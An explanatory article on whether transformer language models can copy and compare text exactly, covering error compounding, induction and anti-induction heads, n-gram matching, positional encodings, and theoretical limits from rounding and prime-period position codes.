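# Can transformers copy and compare text exactly, whatever the text says?

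## What counts as copying or comparing text exactly?

Exact copying means reproducing a text character for character. Large language models do this constantly as part of other work, such as when they carry a file name from an instruction into a command, quote a clause from a contract, or repeat a figure from a document in an answer. Exact comparison means deciding whether two texts are identical. Ordinary software does both perfectly with a line or two of code. A language model that retypes a text uses the same network that it uses to write everything else, a transformer. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for building large language models. Any skill the network has at copying comes from training, and researchers are still working out how far that skill extends.

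Suppose a developer pastes 300 calibration readings into a chat and asks for a Python script that contains them and adds them up. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of task with lists of 100, 300 and 500 decimal numbers. The numbers in their sample prompts have 28 digits each, so a list of 300 contains 8,400 digits. The addition is easy, and the risk is in copying the numbers. If the model drops a reading or changes a 7 to a 1, the script still runs but prints the wrong total. A reviewer who checks the script's logic is unlikely to check all 8,400 digits. Haque and colleagues point to allowlists (lists of what a system permits), where one missing entry changes the policy, and to cryptographic constants, where one wrong digit can break a verification step.

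Some copying errors are detected immediately. Many coding agents edit a file by quoting the old text and supplying the new, and a strict editing tool rejects the edit if the quoted text does not occur exactly in the file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that this strict matching causes the majority of agent errors in practice. The intended change is clear, but the quotation differs from the file in its indentation or a trailing space.

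### The parts of a transformer that matter for copying

A model processes text as tokens rather than characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, single characters or short runs of digits. A long decimal number becomes several tokens, and different models' tokenizers split it differently. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on strings of two symbols. They had to write the symbols as 0 and 1 for some models and as 000 and 111 for others, because some tokenizers merge neighbouring zeros and ones.

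The model then writes one token at a time. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one weighted by the scores, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The answer ends when the model produces a special end marker. In a copying task, a model that has written the first *k* tokens of the source has to produce token *k* + 1, or the end marker if the source has only *k* tokens.

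Information travels between positions by attention, which is a weighted lookup. Every position carries three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at the current position with the key at each position up to and including it, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values:

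output = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

If one weight is close to 1, the lookup in effect fetches a single token's value. Copying needs that weight to be on the right source token. If two source tokens get a weight of 0.5 each, the output is a blend of their values, which gives the model little basis for choosing between them. Each attention head performs one such lookup. A layer runs many heads in parallel, and a model stacks many layers.

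The score from comparing a query with a key doesn't depend on word order, so most transformers add a positional encoding. RoPE (rotary position embedding), the usual choice in current models, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, which makes the score depend on the distance between them. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) lowers the score by an amount that grows with that distance. NoPE (no positional encoding) adds nothing, so the model gets information about order only from the rule that each position can attend to itself and earlier positions but not later ones.

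### Exact copies, exact match and content-independence

An output is an exact copy if it is identical to its source and stops in the right place. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, require the model to write every source token and then the end marker. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, check only as many output tokens as the source contains, so a model that copied perfectly and then kept writing would pass. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, had models reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. They found two main kinds of error: overruns, where the model writes past the end of the source, and plausible but wrong tokens inside the passage.

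Exact match is the share of outputs that contain no errors. It is much stricter than the share of correct tokens. A copy of 1,000 tokens with one mistake scores 99.9% by tokens and zero by exact match. Published figures also depend on which differences a test counts as errors. Haque and colleagues search the output for each number separately, so order and duplicates don't affect the score, but a rounded number counts as missing. Wen and colleagues extract the numbers from the answer and compare the sequence, so spacing doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues count even damaged formatting as a failure.

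A model compares text exactly if it answers "identical" when every character matches and "different" when even one character differs, however long the texts are. A model that only judges whether texts look alike would score well on a test made up of identical pairs and very different pairs, so the informative pairs are those with a single small difference.

A method of copying is content-independent if it works equally well whatever the text contains, including repetition, nonsense, spelling mistakes or sentences that read like instructions. A computer's file-copy command has this property because it moves bytes whatever they encode. An average score cannot establish that a model has it, because the model could copy practically all random strings and still fail on a page of zeros, which random drawing almost never produces. Jelassi and colleagues use this kind of average, measuring error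 as a probability over randomly drawn strings, whereas Guo and colleagues require one fixed set of weights to copy every string up to a chosen maximum length.

Copying from the context is also a different ability from reciting training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes verbatim memorization as a model exactly reproducing text from its training set. The usual test, which *FictionalQA* (2025) follows, gives the model the first part of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest, which is not in the prompt. In a copying test, the whole text is in the prompt, and it can be a random string that nobody has written before. A model asked to copy a famous speech could use both abilities, which is one reason to test copying on random material.

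### How small errors add up

Under exact match, a single wrong token makes the copy fail, whatever tokens follow. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this formally. If a model gets each token wrong with probability *ε*, and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect copy of *n* tokens is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, so long copies require very low error rates.

| Accuracy per token | Exact copies at 100 tokens | At 1,000 tokens | At 5,000 tokens |
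|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically none |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The share of perfect copies depends on the expected number of errors per copy, *ε* times *n*. If a model averages one error per copy, about 37% of its copies are perfect, and if it averages half an error, about 61% are. For 99% of copies to be perfect at 5,000 tokens, a model can make only about two errors per million tokens.

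Real errors are not independent, so the table is only approximate. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) criticize the formula as a general description of language models. They cite an estimate that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and argue that the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. They propose separate error rates for the two groups, which makes predicted reliability fall far more slowly with length. Much of their argument does not apply to exact copying, because they count a swapped synonym as harmless and because every token in a list of random digits depends on a distant source. But copying errors are also unevenly distributed. Zhang and colleagues found them concentrated at tokens where the model scored the source token and its nearest rival almost equally.

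At the same accuracy per token, more copies are perfect when errors are bunched together. Suppose a model makes 1,000 copies of 1,000 tokens each at 99.9% accuracy per token, for 1,000 errors in all. If the errors are independent, they spoil about 630 copies, but if they all fall in ten copies, the other 990 are perfect. Error rates can also rise with length. In experiments by Haque and colleagues, accuracy per number fell as the lists grew, so an error rate measured on short lists would have been far too low for long ones, though they could not rule out that some outputs had hit a length limit.

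### Two ways to find the next token

How a model keeps its place in the source affects where it makes errors. Wen and colleagues distinguish two procedures, and a short example shows the difference. Suppose the source is 4 7 9 2 5 7 9 3, with each digit as one token, and the model has written 4 7 9 so far. The next token should be 2.

Position-based copying finds the next token by its position in the source. For example, after the model has output three tokens, it copies the fourth token of the source, whatever that token is.

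Context-based copying finds the last few tokens of the copy in the source and writes whatever comes after them there. Suppose it matches two tokens and the source is the list of readings 4 7 9 2 5 7 9 3. After writing 4 7 9, it looks for 7 9, which occurs once before a 2 and once before a 3, and the match doesn't determine which to write. Choosing 3 produces 4 7 9 3, which omits four readings. The same ambiguity arises after the second 7 9, where choosing 2 sends the copy back to the middle of the list and can produce 4 7 9 2 5 7 9 2 5 7 9 3. Every pair of neighbours in both faulty lists also occurs in the source, so the errors are hard to see by eye.

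Matching more tokens helps here, since 4 7 9 and 5 7 9 differ. A run of *n* consecutive tokens is an *n*-gram, and Jelassi and colleagues show that copying by *n*-gram lookup is perfect as long as no *n*-gram occurs twice in the source. Random text rarely repeats a long *n*-gram, but periodic measurements and tables full of zeros often do.

A list of eight 7s is the extreme case. A search for 7 7 7 finds six matches in the source, five followed by another 7 and one at the end, and the result is the same after five copied tokens as after eight. The only difficulty is knowing when to stop, and Guo and colleagues use strings like this to isolate it.

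Position-based copying handles repetition, but the transformer has to work out how far back to look. If a single separator stands between source and copy, the token to fetch at every step is as many positions back as the source is long, so 8 for the list above and 300 for a source of 300 tokens. Because a fixed distance works for only one source length, the model has to derive the distance from where each source begins and ends. Context-based copying doesn't need this distance. A few attention layers can do it with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current context and copy what followed.

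### Can, learns to, and still does at greater length

Unlike context-based copying, position-based copying is correct for every string. We can't yet conclude anything about transformers from this, because people often confuse three separate questions about what a network does.

Expressivity is whether any setting of a model's weights can do the task. Researchers answer this with proofs, either constructing such weights by hand or showing that none exist. Learnability is whether training on a finite set of examples finds such a setting. Length generalization is the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) uses the term in its strongest sense, to mean accuracy on strings of any length after training on strings of bounded length.

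In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with experiments on 19 tasks. On parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, small transformers failed to fit even their training examples. The researchers attributed this to an obstacle in training, not a limit on what weights could express. On matching brackets nested to a limited depth, transformers learned the task at the lengths they trained on. But none passed when trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, across three model sizes and nine positional encodings.

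Across the tasks, predictions that something would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to the hand-built constructions behind many of the "easy" predictions, which training is not guaranteed to find. Similarly, a proof that some two-layer transformer copies every string up to a given length relies on weights that a mathematician chose, which a deployed model's training may not have produced.

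## How does a transformer find the next token to copy?

Researchers examine the attention heads of trained models and switch some of them off to see which copying method training produces. Most of this work concerns the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in different layers that together carry out context-based copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of this circuit and builds on earlier work at the AI company Anthropic.

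### The induction circuit, step by step

Suppose the source is 5 8 2 6, followed by a separator, and the model has written 5 8 so far. The next token should be 2.

Each position in a transformer has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a description of the token at that position. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. The induction circuit adds a piece of information in one layer and uses it in a later one:

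1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the position before it and stores a description of the token there. The position that holds the 2 now also carries the information that an 8 came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head makes a query from the current token, which is the second 8. It makes its keys from the stored predecessors, not from the tokens themselves. The best match is therefore the position that holds the 2.
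3. The induction head fetches the value at that position, which describes the 2, and its output raises the score of 2 as the next token.

The model writes 2, and the same steps then lead it to write 6. In the source, the token after 6 is the separator, so the circuit alone would promote a second separator. Some other part of the model has to produce the end marker.

Step 2, matching, depends on the weights that make queries and keys, called the query-key circuit. Step 3, copying, depends on the output-value circuit, the weights that make values and turn them into the head's output. Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head requires both matching and copying. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and it must raise that token's score.

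The rule is the same for any tokens, but it picks out a single token to copy only if the same token has followed every earlier use of the current one. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Once induction heads had formed, their model was better at completing later uses of the name "Dursley", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

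The circuit needs two layers because the key at the 2 has to contain information about the 8 before it, and an earlier layer has to put it there. The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed induction heads. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key was a learned blend of two neighbouring keys:

new key at position *j* = *a* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *a*) × (key at *j* − 1)

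With this change, one-layer models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seems to have a second version of the circuit. A head in an early layer finds the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that position. This version still starts by matching a token, so repeated tokens are a problem for it too.

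### What happens when researchers remove the heads

Olsson and colleagues switched off heads one at a time in small models and found that, in those built only from attention layers, almost all of the benefit from earlier text came from induction heads. They had no such tests for their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so they relied on timing. Induction heads appeared in the same short stretch of training in which the models' use of context improved sharply. They measured use of context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which covers much more than copying.

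In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) measured copying more directly by giving the smallest GPT-2 model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and recording how much better the model predicted the second block than the first. Fixing the outputs of the five recognised induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of this improvement. Doing the same to 30 heads, including those five, removed 94.7%, while random groups of 30 typically removed about 2%. Many of the heads that contribute to copying therefore aren't recognised as induction heads, and most of them have little effect when removed alone.

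Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found similar redundancy in a two-layer model that learned to label images from two labelled examples. Removing its strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. But the model still scored 98% when that head was the only one left on in its layer, so removing heads one at a time would have made the strongest head look almost irrelevant.

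Singh and colleagues also studied how the circuit forms. They held parts of it in their finished state from the start of training and watched the rest develop. They found three sub-circuits, which handle the previous-token step, the query-key match, and the copying of the fetched label to the output. Each one improved smoothly when the other two were already in place. When all three were learned together, performance plateaued for a long time and then jumped suddenly. Adding more kinds of image slowed the matching part, while adding more labels slowed the copying part, which earlier researchers had often assumed was easy to learn.

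Larger pretrained models depend on induction heads too, though perhaps less completely. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial token sequences that models had to learn from context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

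Researchers usually identify induction heads by a score, the share of attention that a head gives to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence. A high score shows where a head attends, but not how much the model relies on it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with models that have an extra head built for copying. The ordinary models had 13 to 15 high-scoring heads and copied random sequences less accurately as the distance to the source grew. The modified models had four such heads, not counting the built-in one, and copied almost perfectly.

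In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) raised attention heads' induction scores by mixing short copied sequences into the training data. Removing the highest-scoring heads then did less damage than in models trained on natural text alone, which suggests that the extra induction activity was partly redundant. Sabry and Belz measured how well the models learned tasks from examples, not how accurately the models copied.

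### Copying tokens and copying meaning

Models can also copy ordinary text in a way that doesn't preserve it exactly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads. When the next word consists of several tokens, a concept head attends to the word's last token, where the model tends to store the meaning of the whole word.

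Disabling the main token heads in Meta's Llama-2-7b left it unable to copy random tokens, though it could still copy lists of English words. Disabling concept heads instead made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms but left word-for-word copying intact. The results were similar in two other models and less clear in a fourth.

With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated, keeping the general meaning but dropping a phrase and changing the word order. Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a different construction with the same purpose. An intact model has both token heads and concept heads, and the concept heads help it copy meaningful text but not random strings. If the token heads fail on meaningful text, the concept heads can still produce something that reads well.

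### Why models copy forwards better than backwards

A model copying 5 8 2 6 in reverse first writes 6, then has to find the 2 that came before it in the original. The induction circuit's previous-token head has already stored that 2 at the position of the original 6. An anti-induction head matches the 6 just written to the original 6 and retrieves the stored 2. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) proposed this circuit as the mirror image of the induction circuit, and showed that copying is equally hard in either direction under a formal theory of what transformers can learn.

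Pretrained models were nevertheless better at copying forwards than in reverse, and at finding the token after a given one than the token before it. Veitsman and colleagues found this gap when they tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. The gap appeared with every model, prompt and length. It remained when the prompt contained examples but no instructions, so words such as "right" or "forward" did not cause it.

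When the same team then removed the induction heads, forward copying collapsed but backward copying hardly changed. When they removed the anti-induction heads instead, only backward copying collapsed. The two results together are stronger evidence than a single removal, because general damage to the model would have harmed both tasks. In models that the team had trained further on the task, removing the relevant heads reduced accuracy to zero.

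Veitsman and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces stronger induction heads than anti-induction heads because copying forwards is more natural, since a phrase that recurs in ordinary text nearly always recurs in the same order. They did not analyse the training data, but an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model supports their view. Further training on backward copying strengthened the model's anti-induction heads and largely removed the gap between forward and backward copying.

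A small amount of training may not be enough. Sabry and Belz mixed reversed sequences of random tokens into the pretraining data of models with up to 1 billion parameters, but the models' anti-induction scores stayed near zero. The reversed sequences were only part of the data and became rarer as training went on, whereas Veitsman and colleagues trained their model on the task alone.

The asymmetry also affects practical tasks. Veitsman and colleagues gave models a software project's history, with the newest change first, and asked them to list the commit hashes, the strings that identify each change. Llama-3 models were almost perfect when they kept the original order and less accurate when they had to reverse it. Qwen models could not do the task in either order.

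### Heads that suppress copying

Some researchers use "anti-induction" differently, for heads that make a copied token less likely. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its score. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a GPT-2 head, L10H7, had this effect across several datasets.

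Suppression is useful in ordinary prose. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be Mary, even though John appears more often. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed this task through the training of the Pythia models, whose intermediate versions are published. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model scored the repeated name higher in about 68% of prompts. Heads that copied the repeated name were already active, but the head that would later suppress it was not. Inserting the fully trained version of that head into early versions of models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that full training brought.

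An exact copy must repeat every name that the original repeats, so suppression could work against the copying heads. These experiments concern the choice of a single word and don't measure how often suppression causes errors in long copies.

### Matching several tokens at once

More elaborate circuits reduce ambiguous matches by matching whole *n*-grams. Each key stores several preceding tokens, and each query stores several recent tokens.

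Jelassi and colleagues measured how many preceding tokens a trained transformer matches to find the next token to copy. They trained a model of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters, then tested it on strings that contained some *n*-gram twice, usually with a different token after each copy. Accuracy stayed about the same for duplicates of up to four tokens and began to fall at five. A simple program that looks up the last five tokens had a similar pattern of success and failure, since its lookup is ambiguous only when all five recur.

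Matching five tokens was enough for nearly every training string, so matching more would rarely have helped the model. A random string of 300 letters contains about 66 pairs of identical two-letter runs, but the chance that any five-letter run occurs twice is only about 0.4%. Strings of zeros and ones require much longer matches. At a length of 100, a run has to be 18 tokens long before the chance of a duplicate falls below 1%.

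The model's positional encoding also favoured *n*-gram lookup. Jelassi and colleagues used Hard-ALiBi, which they had designed for their proof that a transformer can copy by this method. In Hard-ALiBi, some heads attend only to the last few tokens, and others attend to the whole text without any information about position. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn *n*-gram lookup when its architecture suits the method, but the figure of five tokens is specific to this model and its data.

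Pretrained models also tend to make copying errors where a match is ambiguous. Veitsman and colleagues asked Llama and Qwen models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of random lorem ipsum. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different places. In copies of roughly the right length, errors began almost exclusively after ambiguous tokens. The same models copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, even when characters repeated. Matching a single character could not achieve this, so the models must use a longer context, information about position, or both.

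### Mixing matching with position

Wen and colleagues looked for both methods in a small model with RoPE. The model had two heads in its first layer and one in its second. They trained it to copy strings of 1 to 100 tokens made up of two symbols, one of which was usually more common. Special tokens marked the start and end of the source. The researchers then drew attention maps, grids that show how strongly each position attends to every earlier one.

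In one of the two patterns in the first layer, many positions attended to the special tokens around the source, which shows up as horizontal stripes on the map. The model can use these tokens as fixed reference points to work out how far along the source or the copy it is, as position-based copying requires.

In the other pattern, each position attended to tokens a fixed distance back, which appears as diagonal lines in the attention map. Wen and colleagues interpret these lines as local matching like that of induction heads. But no earlier layer has stored each token's predecessor for a first-layer head to match against, so the diagonals may instead come from the model collecting neighbouring tokens for the second layer to compare.

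The two patterns should fail in different ways. Training covers only a limited range of distances from the anchors, so the position-based part should become unreliable on longer strings. Local matching should fail on repetitive strings, even at lengths seen in training. Wen and colleagues show the second kind of failure on a 100-token string. The second-layer head attended to the correct source tokens, but at regular intervals it also gave large weights to wrong tokens nearby.

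Attention maps are weaker evidence than head removals because they do not show what the model would do without a given attention pattern. These maps also come from a tiny model that learned only to copy. Wen and colleagues conjecture that frontier models, the most capable ones available, use the same mixture. They note that these models copy less accurately both when strings are longer and when they are more repetitive. But longer strings also tend to contain more repeats, so a model that relied entirely on local matching could show the same decline.

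## Can a transformer copy every string in principle?

A transformer can copy every string up to a chosen maximum length, however repetitive the string is. Guo and colleagues proved this with a two-layer design that also stops in the right place. But their design handles position in an unusual way, and they proved that some more familiar designs cannot do the same at any width. These results cover what a transformer can compute in principle, not what it learns in training.

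The maximum length is needed because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a model with bounded weights can give one token's attention score only a bounded lead over another's. If the correct token can get at most 1,000 times as much attention as any other token, it receives at most about 0.1% of the attention in a context of a million tokens, and the other tokens together outweigh it.

For a fixed context length, finding the next token to copy is a simple matter of locating the separator, counting the tokens after it and looking up the matching position in the source. Guo and colleagues show that a very shallow logic circuit can do this if each context length gets its own circuit, but a transformer has to use the same weights at every length.

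### Copying by matching *n*-grams

Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do context-based copying with very few resources. In the first layer, heads that attend only to the last few tokens combine the latest *n*-gram into a short code called a hash. In the second layer, a head that attends to the entire text finds the place in the source with the same hash, and the model outputs the token that follows it.

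For any *n*, their theorem provides a transformer whose chance of miscopying a string is below the chance that the string contains a repeated *n*-gram. The theorem covers strings of 2*n* to *D*ⁿ tokens, where *D* is the number of possible tokens.

For random strings of length *L*, the chance of a repeat has a simple bound:

chance of a repeated *n*-gram < *L*² × *D*⁻ⁿ

A string of *L* tokens has fewer than *L*²/2 pairs of starting positions, and the *n*-grams at any two positions match with probability *D*⁻ⁿ. Multiplying *L*²/2 by *D*⁻ⁿ gives half the stated bound.

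A model that matches eight letters at a time should miscopy fewer than one in 200,000 random strings of 1,000 letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible runs of eight letters, so the bound is 1,000² divided by 209 billion, or about 0.000005.

With two symbols instead of 26, there are only 256 possible runs of eight. The formula gives about 3,900, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem also doesn't apply, because the string's length, 1,000, is greater than 256. A repeat is certain, since a run of eight can start at 993 places in the string. To get a bound as low as the one for letters, the model would have to match 38 binary symbols at a time.

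A hash that distinguishes all runs of eight letters needs about 38 bits, and one for 16 letters needs only about 76. Yet with 16-letter matches, the same bound of 0.000005 holds for random strings of more than 450 million letters. In this sense, Jelassi and colleagues describe transformers as able to copy strings of exponential length. A model with a fixed-size memory can't copy this way because it has to store the string itself.

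The theorem applies to repetitive text but guarantees nothing useful about it. If every string in a collection contains a repeated *n*-gram, as every long table of zeros does, the upper bound on the error is 100%. The model may still copy these strings correctly, since a repeat does no harm when the same token follows both occurrences. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the model stops copying at the right point.

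### Why copying by position takes more than one layer

Position-based copying avoids the problem of repeats, and Wen and colleagues studied how many layers it needs. Their first theorem concerns shift-invariant positional encodings, such as RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE, in which the attention score depends on the two tokens and the distance between them, but not on their absolute positions.

Copying is difficult because the distance back to the next token to copy depends on the length of the source. In a one-layer model, the query comes from the current token alone, because no earlier layer has added information to it. If the model has just written a 0, its query is the same whether the source has three tokens or five, so it favors the same distances in both cases.

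Wen and colleagues conclude that no one-layer transformer with such an encoding can copy all binary strings of up to five symbols. Their formal model has one attention head, with only a linear step between the head's output and the scores for 0 and 1. The proof as printed has a gap, which makes the figure of five less certain than the general obstacle. It compares the predictions for the sources 100 and 001 as if the two contexts differed only in the source, but the parts already copied, 10 and 00, also differ.

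The obstacle also depends on measuring distance along a single line of text. Wen and colleagues show that one layer is enough with 2D-RoPE, their encoding, which numbers each token by row and column.

### How two layers can do it with RoPE

With a second layer, a RoPE model can compute each token's position and then use it to find the match. Wen and colleagues prove this by choosing the weights by hand. Their prompt has at least two marker tokens before the source and at least two more between the source and the copy.

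1. In the first layer, each source token attends to the two markers just before the source. The weights and one slow RoPE rotation make the score of one marker rise gradually with distance, while the score of the other stays constant. The output is a blend of the two markers' values, and its proportions reveal how far the token is from the start of the source.
2. Each token in the copy does the same with the two markers just before the copy.
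3. In the second layer, the current position finds the source token whose blend has the matching proportions. The weights build in a shift of one place, so this is the next token to copy.

These steps don't depend on the content of the source, so the method works on any binary string, including a long run of zeros. Its weakness is that neighbouring positions are hard to distinguish. The ratio between the two attention weights rises only from 1 to about 2 over the whole permitted length. If the maximum is 10,000 tokens, the ratios for neighbouring tokens differ by less than 0.01%, so the second layer needs large weights to turn this difference into a clear choice.

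The permitted length therefore depends on the size of the weights. The theorem measures this by the norm *ρ*, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and applies when *ρ* is above 10,000:

maximum length = *ρ*² / (1000 log *ρ*)

A norm of 20,000 is enough for about 40,000 tokens, and a norm of 40,000 for about 150,000.

The proof uses exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring numbers are between 0.4% and 0.8% apart, which is far too coarse to record differences of 0.01%. The task in the theorem also has no end marker, so a model could perform it without being able to stop.

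### How rounding makes a model lose count

Guo and colleagues accounted for both stopping and limited precision, and proved that some designs cannot copy long runs of a single token. Their proof covers models whose only positional signal is a penalty on attention scores that depends on distance and eventually becomes constant. It applies to NoPE because NoPE's penalty is always zero. It also applies to Hard-ALiBi, the encoding in the *n*-gram construction, if the windows are not too long. It applies to ALiBi if the software computes each penalty by adding a fixed amount to the previous one and rounding, but not if it multiplies the distance by a slope.

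With exact arithmetic, such a model could still count repeated tokens. If a head gives equal weight to one start marker and to every token in a run of 7s, the marker's share of the attention is 1/9 after eight 7s and 1/10 after nine, and it keeps shrinking as the run grows. Later layers could, in principle, compute the length of the run from that share.

Rounding destroys this information. If a calculator keeps three significant digits and adds 1 over and over, its total gets stuck at 1,000, because 1,001 rounds back to 1,000. In bfloat16, the total gets stuck at 256.

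To compute attention, a model keeps two kinds of running total, one for the weights and one for the weighted values. Each additional 7 changes a given total by the same amount. Once rounding stops the totals from changing, more 7s don't affect the output.

The proof applies this effect layer by layer. A total that keeps adding the same amount moves in only one direction, and a number with *p* bits can take at most 2ᵖ values, so the total must stop changing after at most 2ᵖ additions. Before the first layer, all the 7s have identical representations. After it, the 7s far enough into the run are still identical, because each one attends to the same beginning, a stretch of 7s long enough that the totals have stopped changing, and the same arrangement of close neighbours. The next layer therefore also starts with a long stretch of identical tokens, and the same argument applies.

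With p-bit arithmetic, each layer adds at most 2ᵖ tokens, plus the distance over which the layer's penalty varies, to the length over which the model can count correctly. A two-layer NoPE model with 8-bit arithmetic can therefore count correctly over at most 2 × 256 = 512 tokens.

If that model is given a source of 1,000 7s, it has to write another 7 after the 999th and the end marker after the 1,000th. Both steps lie beyond 512, so the model computes exactly the same scores at each. If it always takes the highest-scoring token, it either keeps writing 7s until the context is full or stops too early, depending on whether 7 or the end marker scores higher. Random sampling would not help, because the chance of stopping would be the same at every step and the length of the copy would be random.

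Adding layers or bits helps, but adding heads or making the model wider doesn't, because the totals in every head stop changing by the same point. Guo and colleagues show that these designs fail for large maximum lengths if the number of layers times 2ᵖ grows more slowly than the maximum length. Hard-ALiBi models at the low precision that suffices for *n*-gram hashing meet this condition unless they are extremely deep. They can copy very long random strings, but they can't copy a long run of one letter and then stop.

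The theorem is less restrictive at the precision real systems use. A two-layer NoPE model is guaranteed to fail by about 131,000 tokens with 16-bit numbers, but only by more than eight billion with 32-bit numbers, which attention software often uses for its running totals. A model may fail much earlier. The proof also assumes that the software adds the terms one by one from left to right. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the argument holds for other orders of addition, such as summing separate blocks and then combining them.

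The predicted failure resembles one seen in deployed models, which sometimes continue a long run of one letter well past its end. The resemblance suggests that rounding may be the cause, but doesn't show that it is.

### Counting with small primes

A run of identical tokens also causes trouble for a reason unrelated to rounding. Methods such as RoPE and ALiBi change how much attention each token gets, but not the values that attention fetches. If every token in the run has the same value, shifting attention among them doesn't change the output. Position can then affect the output only by changing how much attention goes to tokens outside the run, such as the markers in the two-layer RoPE construction.

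Guo and colleagues instead put position into the value itself. They use VO-rotation, a technique that Jianlin Su described in 2025, which rotates values and outputs where ordinary RoPE rotates queries and keys. When a head fetches a value from *d* positions back, the value arrives turned by an angle that depends on *d*. In a head with period *q*, the result is a point on a circle:

(cos(2π*d*/*q*), sin(2π*d*/*q*))

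This works like the hand of a clock with *q* hours. If *q* is 5, the hand returns to its starting position every five tokens, so it shows only the remainder when the distance is divided by 5. Several clocks, each with a different prime *q*, can together identify any distance up to a limit.

| Distance from the marker | Remainder for 5 | For 7 | For 11 | For 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
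| 18 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 22 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 5,022 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Distances 17 and 22 look the same on the first clock but differ on the other three. By the Chinese remainder theorem, two distances agree on all four clocks only if they differ by a multiple of 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. For example, 17 and 5,022 differ by 5,005, so they look the same on all four clocks.

The two layers use the clocks as follows:

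1. In the first layer, every head puts all its attention on a marker. For source tokens this is the marker at the start of the source, and for copied tokens it is the marker at the start of the copy. The heads record the distance from that marker on their clocks.
2. In the second layer, the current position moves each of its clock hands forward by one step and looks for the source position with the same readings.
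3. The model writes the token it finds there. If it finds the marker that ends the source, it produces the end marker.

For a source of eight 7s, the clocks read 3, 1, 8 and 8 after the eighth copied token. Moving each clock forward one step gives 4, 2, 9 and 9, which is position 9, where the source ends, so the model needs no separate rule for stopping. After the fifth token, the same procedure leads to position 6, which holds another 7. The model never compares one 7 with another, so it copies a run of identical tokens as easily as a random string.

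The match in the second layer has to be decisive. For each candidate position, the model adds up one term per clock:

score = Σ [cos(2π × difference / *q*) − 1]

Here the difference is the candidate's distance from its marker minus the target distance. Each term is zero when the clocks agree and negative when they don't, so only a candidate that matches on every clock scores zero. The construction then multiplies the scores by a large constant, which makes the attention weights of all other positions so small that they round to exactly zero. Rounding makes the NoPE model fail, but here it gives the correct token all the attention.

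When looking for token 17 in a 6,000-token source, a model with only these four clocks would match tokens 17 and 5,022 perfectly and fetch a blend of the two. Guo and colleagues trained small models with the same four periods, and these failed abruptly on random strings just past 5,005 tokens. A fifth clock with period 17 raises the limit to 85,085 tokens.

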